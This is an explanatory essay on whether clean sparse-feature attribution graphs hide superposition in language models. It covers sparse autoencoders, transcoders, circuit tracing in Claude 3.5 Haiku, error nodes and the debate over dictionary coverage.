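# Whether clean sparse feature attributions hide superposition in language models

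## Superposition, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a neural network to study how it produces its outputs. In language models, much of this research since 2023 has relied on two tools. A sparse dictionary breaks a model's internal state on a piece of text into a short list of features, which are properties such as "this text is about Texas". An attribution graph connects those features with arrows that record how much each one contributed to the others and to the word the model produced. These graphs are often small, yet many researchers think language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Either the model is simpler than superposition suggests, at least on a single prompt, or the method leaves out some of the model's complexity.

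### How a language model holds its features

A transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer changes the stream twice, and both changes are additions:

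stream after attention = stream + outputs of the attention heads

stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP block

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP block, also called the feed-forward block, works within a single position. Each of its hidden units, called MLP neurons, applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the stream's components to get one number, its activation. Every block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier blocks wrote, and attribution graphs depend on this.

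Neurons looked like the natural unit to study, and some do respond to one recognisable thing. Many don't. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the usual explanation its standard form. They treated a feature as a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations. When feature i is present with strength fᵢ, the model adds fᵢ times its direction wᵢ, so the activation vector is

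h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The dot product of h with a feature's direction reads out that feature's value. This readout is exact if all the feature directions are perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m, so a model that uses them can represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because each readout also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

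Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends on how often features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension. One is written as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU, the function that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, reads one feature off the positive side, and another ReLU reads the other off the negative side. Both readings are right unless the features occur together, when +1 and −1 cancel. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, that happens with probability p², and the expected squared error over both features is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and reading the other as always absent gives an expected squared error of p. For features present one time in a hundred,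 the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, fifty times as much. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise through training. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a network to compress these inputs into a narrower layer and reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five features of differing importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without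 the ReLU, the same network never represented more features than it had dimensions.

These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the argument that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

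### Three features in two dimensions

A slightly larger example shows what a threshold can and can't correct. Three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have pairwise dot products of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle in their trained networks, and it has the smallest total squared overlap possible for three unit vectors in a plane. If every active feature has strength 1, the readouts are as follows.

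| Active features | Raw readouts | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and recovery is exact. An observer who saw only the ReLU's outputs would see no sign that three features share a plane.

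With two features active, interference from each halves the other's reading. The ReLU removes the false −1 on the absent feature but doesn't correct the readings of the two that are present. The first readout alone can't distinguish a lone feature at half strength from a pair at full strength. Subtracting the smallest raw readout from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives the correct values of 1, 1, 0, but this requires comparing the readouts with one another, which a separate threshold on each doesn't do. When all three features are active, their vectors cancel and leave the same state as an input with no features, so no method of reading that state can tell the two inputs apart.

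Interference can also be positive. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, one active feature gives each of its neighbours a reading of about 0.31, which a plain ReLU lets through. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned a small negative bias, which cuts off these weak readings, and longer feature vectors, which compensate for the bias's reduction of the true readings.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

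In a toy model the experimenter knows the directions in advance. In a language model nobody does, and the commonest way of estimating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list:

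fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the vector the encoder uses to detect dictionary feature i, dᵢ is the direction the decoder writes for it, and b and cᵢ are constants that training also sets. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty that grows with total activation, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each x from few entries. The researcher chooses both λ, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 entries on the same 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating a dictionary's size as a count of the model's features.

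The SAE encoder is deliberately limited to one linear step followed by one threshold, which is roughly what an MLP layer can do. Classical sparse-coding algorithms, which search for the best short combination of directions, can recover features from fewer dimensions than any single linear map needs. Bricken and colleagues worried that such algorithms were too strong and might find features that the model cannot use. The threshold also filters out interference, as it does in the toy network, so weak cross-talk disappears from the list of active features whether or not the model's own later layers are equally free of it.

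An SAE describes a state, and explaining a computation requires the steps between states. Between an SAE feature before an MLP block and one after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with every input. To get round this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders. A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it takes in what an MLP block takes in and learns to produce what the block puts out:

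‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ(x)|

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ(x) is the activation of its i-th feature. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one then splits into two factors:

activation of the earlier feature × (vector it writes · vector the later feature reads)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product in brackets, the virtual weight, does not, so anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same calculation to the starting vectors of tokens. For one transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens that fed it most strongly were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, so they inferred that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

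Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each, Dunefsky and colleagues saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Transcoders' reconstruction accuracy is less settled. Dunefsky and colleagues found them as good as SAEs or better on three small models, while Shi and colleagues note that Google's Gemma Scope project found them strictly worse on Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy matters because virtual weights are computed from the transcoder, so they describe the model only as far as the transcoder resembles the MLP block. Shi and colleagues add that nobody carries a bound on the transcoder's reconstruction error through to the attributions.

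Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to a whole model at once with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each dictionary feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Training adds up the squared errors over all layers and applies a sparsity penalty of the form

λ Σ tanh(c × length of the feature's decoder vectors × its activation)

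where c is another constant that the researcher sets. Because tanh levels off, a very strong activation costs hardly more than a fairly strong one, and the penalty comes closer to counting active features than to taxing their size.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten attribution paths because their features can write to multiple layers. When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature tends to recur across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT combined them all into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. With the largest dictionary for each model, an average of 88 features were active per token position in the research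 model and 235 in Haiku.

### Building an attribution graph

The idea of tracing circuits through linear connections between sparse features dates from 2024. Besides the transcoder work, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used such connections to find circuits with one forward and one backward pass. Most later debate concerns the version in *Circuit Tracing*. Ameisen and colleagues introduce it with a graph meant to explain how an 18-layer model, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", completes the invented organisation's acronym with "DAG".

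The construction begins by replacing every MLP block with the CLT's estimate of its output. The resulting replacement model only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT for the research model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time.

The researcher then runs the original model on the prompt, records its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and freezes both at those values. The attention patterns set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the model uses the denominators to rescale the stream before each block. Both depend nonlinearly on the activations, so freezing them makes the route from any active dictionary feature to the input of a later one linear. The resulting graph shows which information moved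 between positions but not why attention moved it there, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The researcher then adds error nodes, which are constants equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate at each layer and token position. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the CLT captured the original computation, because the error nodes by definition supply whatever the CLT missed. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what they affect but not what produced them.

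The arrows themselves are the simplest part. The weight of an arrow from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

In these graphs, a source's contribution to a target feature is its activation multiplied by a virtual weight, so a source with activation 3 and a virtual weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6. The virtual weight sums every linear route from the vectors the source writes to the vector the target reads, both directly along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The arrows into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value to which its threshold is applied, so they fully explain why the feature activated within the local replacement model.

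Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each arrow, rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to one, and collect the results in a matrix A. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output and then, in the graph that remains, the arrows that carry roughly 98% of the influence. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about five-hundredfold. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes.

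A person then groups the remaining features into "supernodes". For example, three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts became one supernode because only the initial D mattered on this prompt. In the finished diagram, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter to a feature for saying "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues treat such a diagram as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing features in the original model.

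An attribution graph reduces ten million dictionary features to a few boxes, and much of that reduction comes from researchers' choices: a sparsity penalty, a restriction to active features, a pruning threshold, and grouping by hand. These choices don't make the graph wrong, but its simplicity alone is not evidence that the model is simple.

### Where superposition could hide

If a graph looks clean but the model behind it uses superposition, the overlap must be somewhere the graph doesn't show, and there are four candidates.

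Superposition may remain in whatever the dictionary leaves out. The largest cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of Ameisen and colleagues had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the research model and 21.7% on Haiku. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe error nodes as containing "everything else". They report that GPT-4, with a 16-million-entry dictionary inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error, but they point out that, in the limit, the dictionary has one entry for every data point and explains very little, even though it reconstructs well.

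Overlap could also survive inside the dictionary if a single feature responds to several concepts. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they traced how the research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The group of features they labelled with Jordan's name included polysemantic ones, among them a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They kept it because it was relevant to this prompt. That is reasonable for explaining one prompt, but the label then describes only part of what the feature responds to.

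The circuit as a whole might also reach the model's output by a different route from the model's own. A CLT learns to match activations, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a perfect match on the training data would leave open whether it had learned the same input-output function as the model. In the Copenhagen example, the model may strengthen a feature layer by layer while the CLT does this in one step. Shi and colleagues distinguish functional substitution from mechanistic faithfulness. A graph can achieve functional substitution, where a replacement preserves the model's behaviour, without achieving mechanistic faithfulness, where the account also predicts the results of changes that nobody used in fitting it.

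The remaining place where superposition could be hidden is the weights between features. Millions of dictionary features write to and read from a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and two unrelated features can have a sizeable virtual weight between them. An attribution graph will rarely show this weight, because each arrow is the source feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight, which is zero when the source is inactive. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such weights was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs.

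There may also be little superposition for attributions to hide. Polysemantic neurons were the original reason for suspecting superposition, but they are weaker evidence than they look. If two features each have their own neuron and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions stay at right angles and don't interfere. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single on-or-off neuron helps predict the next token. Four equally likely features, never present together, are each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. In an early 2025 review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid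 or merely pragmatically useful".

Even in a heavily superposed model, the features active on any one prompt might overlap very little. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where the members of a group always appeared together. The network placed the features within each group at right angles, and features from different groups overlapped. If language models do the same with features that tend to occur in the same text, a graph of a single prompt could be clean because the features active on that prompt barely overlap.

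## The case that attribution graphs are faithful but partial

Ameisen and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, accept that language models use superposition, and they start from that problem. They think a graph looks clean because the dictionary has removed much of the overlap between features and because any one prompt uses only a few of the model's features. They present the graph as a hypothesis to test on the model itself, and they don't claim that it is complete or certainly right.

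Results from larger dictionaries give this view some support. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features. The larger ones reconstructed the model's activations better and scored higher on two automated tests of feature interpretability. CLTs did better on every measure than transcoders trained separately for each layer, and both did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. One would expect this if the dictionaries were recovering concepts that the neurons mix together. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a larger dictionary also has room for narrower features, which are easier to describe whether or not the model uses them.

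Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes. They offer the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but don't guarantee how widely those mechanisms operate.

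### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised a similar sentence, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph for this prompt, labelled its features and grouped them into supernodes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features labelled "say a capital", which push the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer that skips the Texas step, so the model seems to use both strategies in parallel.

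All of this describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. They fixed the feature labels and groupings before measuring any effects. They then inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin", but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's answers were no longer capitals.

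Lindsey and colleagues then tried to replace the middle step. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, gave a graph of the same shape, with California features in the middle and "Sacramento" at the end. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence for the Texas step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have pulled the answer toward Austin. The California features also came from a different sentence, which suggests that later parts of the model use them the same way in both sentences. Swaps that put in something other than a US state needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

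The swap doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much came through the shortcut, because the experimenters chose the strength of the injection. It suggests that the California directions didn't overlap heavily with others in use on this prompt, since heavy overlap would probably have made the injection disturb more than the choice of state. But the California directions could overlap heavily with the millions of features that were inactive on the prompt without affecting the result.

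Because the dictionary is incomplete, an attribution graph is better evidence that a model took a step than that it didn't. In an example from the same paper, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing such features there changed the probability of the final word, so the model was apparently planning its rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no features for the planned words.

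### How much of the model a graph covers

The replacement model's top prediction matches the original model's 50% of the time. This is Ameisen and colleagues' strictest measure of coverage, because an error anywhere in the network can spoil the output. In an attribution graph, error nodes correct these errors, so the researchers needed other scores to measure how much of a graph depends on those nodes.

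The completeness score is the share of the inputs to a graph's nodes that come from dictionary features and tokens rather than error nodes. Each node counts in proportion to its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

The scores can differ widely. Suppose a token feeds one dictionary feature, which feeds the output. The feature and the output each get 80% of their input from the node before them and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, because it measures the share of input at each step that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it counts only the influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the token. With four such steps, completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would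 be about 0.41.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Shorter paths probably account for much of the CLT's higher replacement score. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter paths raise the replacement score whether or not the original model uses them, so the higher score is not in itself evidence of faithfulness.

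Pruning also reduces coverage somewhat. Ameisen and colleagues scored pruned versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", and counted every removed node as an error.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

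Across prompts, the usual tenfold cut in nodes reduced completeness by about 20%. That loss is worth accepting for a graph that is much easier to read, but the published diagrams, which are what most people see, are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score these diagrams because they often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Their completeness would presumably be lower than that of the pruned graphs behind them.

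### Comparing perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the arrows in attribution graphs match effects in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in later features' activations with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered the effects perfectly and 0 that its order was unrelated to the real one. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. A feature's influence on the output in the graph also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct arrow to the output did.

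Part of this agreement comes from the design of the interventions. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs there at values that include the change, and let the model run normally afterwards. They also keep attention fixed. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph, because both come from the same vectors and the same frozen weights. If a graph has feature A exciting B and B exciting C, inhibiting A may weaken B automatically, so the informative test is whether C and the output then change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. By that standard, the answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features.

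In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original research model and in its local replacement, then compared how the whole internal states of the two responded. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the responses was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 differ by at least 36% of their squared length even after the best possible rescaling (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so most of the error at that layer would come from responses that point in somewhat different directions.

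The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their responses were slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation that would otherwise rescale the stream. Whatever the cause, a dictionary that reconstructs the model's ordinary activations better doesn't necessarily reproduce its responses to a change better.

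An addition example from Ameisen and colleagues shows roughly how precise the graphs' predictions are. For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separates the last-digit pathway from those that estimate size, but it predicts the exact answer less reliably when one of them fails.

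### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so some omit the step a reader most wants to understand. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

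Kamath and colleagues addressed this in July 2025 by breaking attention down into pairs of features. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the current one (the query, q) and an earlier one (the key, k):

score = x_q · W x_k

Here W is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each stream as a sum of features with activations f and directions d, the score expands to

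score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, one at each position, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. They also need to know which heads carried a given arrow in the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the contribution of one head is

aₛ × aₜ × (vₜ · OV vₛ) × attention from t's position to s's position

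where a is a feature's activation, v is its vector and OV is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies.

This calculation is impractical in a graph of transcoder features, because the number of routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between adjacent layers. This meant losing the linear treatment of MLP blocks that transcoders allow, so an arrow through an MLP block may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied. They had also tried replacing or reconstructing the attention layers' outputs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

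In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the earlier "Sally", but only in those heads' attention calculation, Haiku began to suggest generic aunts' names. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945. Haiku's answer changed when the researchers suppressed those features there and added them to another option.

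Kamath and colleagues also studied how Haiku answers questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched, and others did so when it clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' inputs was enough to turn Haiku's "Yes" into "No". Contrary to their expectations, they found no clear sign that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one.

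These results fill a large gap in the original method, but the resulting graphs are more complicated. In a version of the first prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", several independent pairs of features contributed to the same heads' scores, and Kamath and colleagues describe even that account as "a dramatic oversimplification". In the Aunt Sally case, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads at once. They think later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, and when they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. Ameisen and colleagues had raised another possibility, that attention has its own superposition, with one behaviour spread over several heads. A single arrow between two words can hide either compensation between heads or this kind of superposition.

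The method also explains a head's attention scores more fully than its attention, because how much the head attends to a position depends on that position's score relative to the others. Many graphs still omit attention. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open-source software for training CLTs and building graphs from them. The software freezes attention patterns, as the 2025 method does.

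### Error nodes and "dark matter"

Kamath and colleagues could not tell how the "correct answer" features arose in the multiple-choice example, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Such gaps raise the broader objection that a sparse dictionary may learn the features that are easy to separate and miss the ones that overlap most. Its graphs would then look clean because the overlap had gone into the error nodes, which have no labels or incoming arrows.

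Sometimes error nodes hide the cause of a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't find what had activated the refusal features. They had expected trouble with such an unusual prompt, but unusual prompts are among those people most want explained.

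Error nodes can matter on ordinary text as well. Shi and colleagues describe sparse feature circuits, an earlier kind of graph built from SAE features. To score a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with its average value and measure how much of the model's performance on the task remains. A score of 1 means the model performs as well as before, and 0 means it performs no better than when everything is replaced with averages. The circuits that people had interpreted scored 0.21. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

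Researchers partly know what these errors contain. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models. "Dark matter" is their term for the variation in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation, then tested the map on held-out activations.

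A linear map from the model's activations explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the SAE's errors, depending on the SAE. It could not have done so if the errors were random. A linear readout also explained 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error in most cases. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large parts of the activation space. They ruled out the simplest alternative, that the map was only correcting for SAEs reconstructing activations about 10% too short.

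*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* then splits the error into the part that the linear map could predict and a remainder it calls nonlinear error. The linear part shrank in larger dictionaries, as it should if it includes features that the smaller dictionaries had no room for. In middle layers, at fixed sparsity, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size regardless of dictionary size. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the journal version of the paper (2025) fits the total unexplained variance with a curve that levels off at 18.6%, of which nonlinear error accounts for 12.2 points. On this curve, going from 16,000 dictionary entries to a million would reduce the unexplained variance from about 31% to 22%.

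The nonlinear part of the error doesn't appear to consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Replacing the original SAE's encoder with a stronger search algorithm slightly reduced the total error but barely changed the nonlinear part. These differences are modest and don't show what the nonlinear part is.

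Leaving out the error also harms the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part. They also recount a dispute over whether SAE errors are unusually damaging. Wes Gurnee had found that these errors hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Others later found that this difference disappeared when they compared SAE errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another.

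This evidence only partly fits the objection. Missing features in the linear error would be superposition in the usual sense, and a larger dictionary should recover some of them, as the circuit-tracing researchers expect. The nonlinear error is a worse problem for these researchers because scaling doesn't seem to remove it. But if it isn't a sparse sum of feature directions, it isn't superposition in the usual sense. Circuit analysis might explain some of this error and begin to trace the inputs to error nodes, since SAEs trained on the preceding attention and MLP outputs predicted up to about 10% of the total error.

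### The cost in training compute

A percentage of unexplained variance doesn't reveal how much of a model's ability depends on the missing part. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that the usual way of reporting SAE performance makes the damage look much smaller than it is. Researchers insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model, measure the prediction loss, and often report

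loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

The denominator of loss recovered comes from an ablation that removes the model's activations at that point. This raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2, the ablated loss is 12, and loss falls with training compute C in proportion to C^(−0.05). A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss of about 2.24. An SAE that raised the loss to the same level would score 97.6%.

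Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage from inserting an SAE by how much training compute would produce an equally weak model. The best result he knew of was one-tenth of the original compute, for the 16-million-entry GPT-4 dictionary. He guessed that most SAEs fell between a tenth and a hundredth. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and studying circuits requires dictionaries at many layers, so the combined damage could be greater.

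Leo Gao, who led the work on that GPT-4 dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), largely agreed. Gao also favoured measuring the damage in compute and considered loss recovered misleading when the baseline is complete ablation. But Gao wanted to measure how well people can explain when each feature activates as well, with explanations that are both necessary and sufficient. Progress would then mean a better trade-off between the two measures. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also accepted the point but noted that the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models. Nanda guessed that SAEs could still be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and thought researchers should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

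In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported disappointing results on downstream tasks and announced that their team would give SAEs a lower priority. They judged SAEs as practical tools, though, and an SAE that does poorly on a task could still support a correct account of one circuit.

The compute argument is a sound warning about coverage, but it doesn't show that a dictionary captures only a tenth of what GPT-4 does. Model performance improves slowly with compute, so a small flaw in the dictionary can reduce performance to that of a model trained with far less compute. The argument also doesn't directly undermine the Dallas experiment, because the rest of Haiku was still running, including everything the CLT had failed to reconstruct, and the answer still changed to match the features that the researchers swapped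 in.

Results from newer dictionaries are mixed and are not expressed in terms of training compute. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Meta's small open model Llama 3.2 1B, and report that the CLTs explain about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs. The resulting graphs have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores in Ameisen and colleagues' "telephone" example, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison does not measure progress.

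A dictionary can miss 20–30% of the variance while error nodes supply only 5% of the weighted inputs in its graphs, because the completeness score counts only what reaches the dictionary's own features and the output. Variation that affects none of these doesn't lower the score. The unknown causes of an error node don't lower it either, because the graph has no arrows into that node. A graph can therefore score high on completeness even when the dictionary leaves out a good deal of computation.

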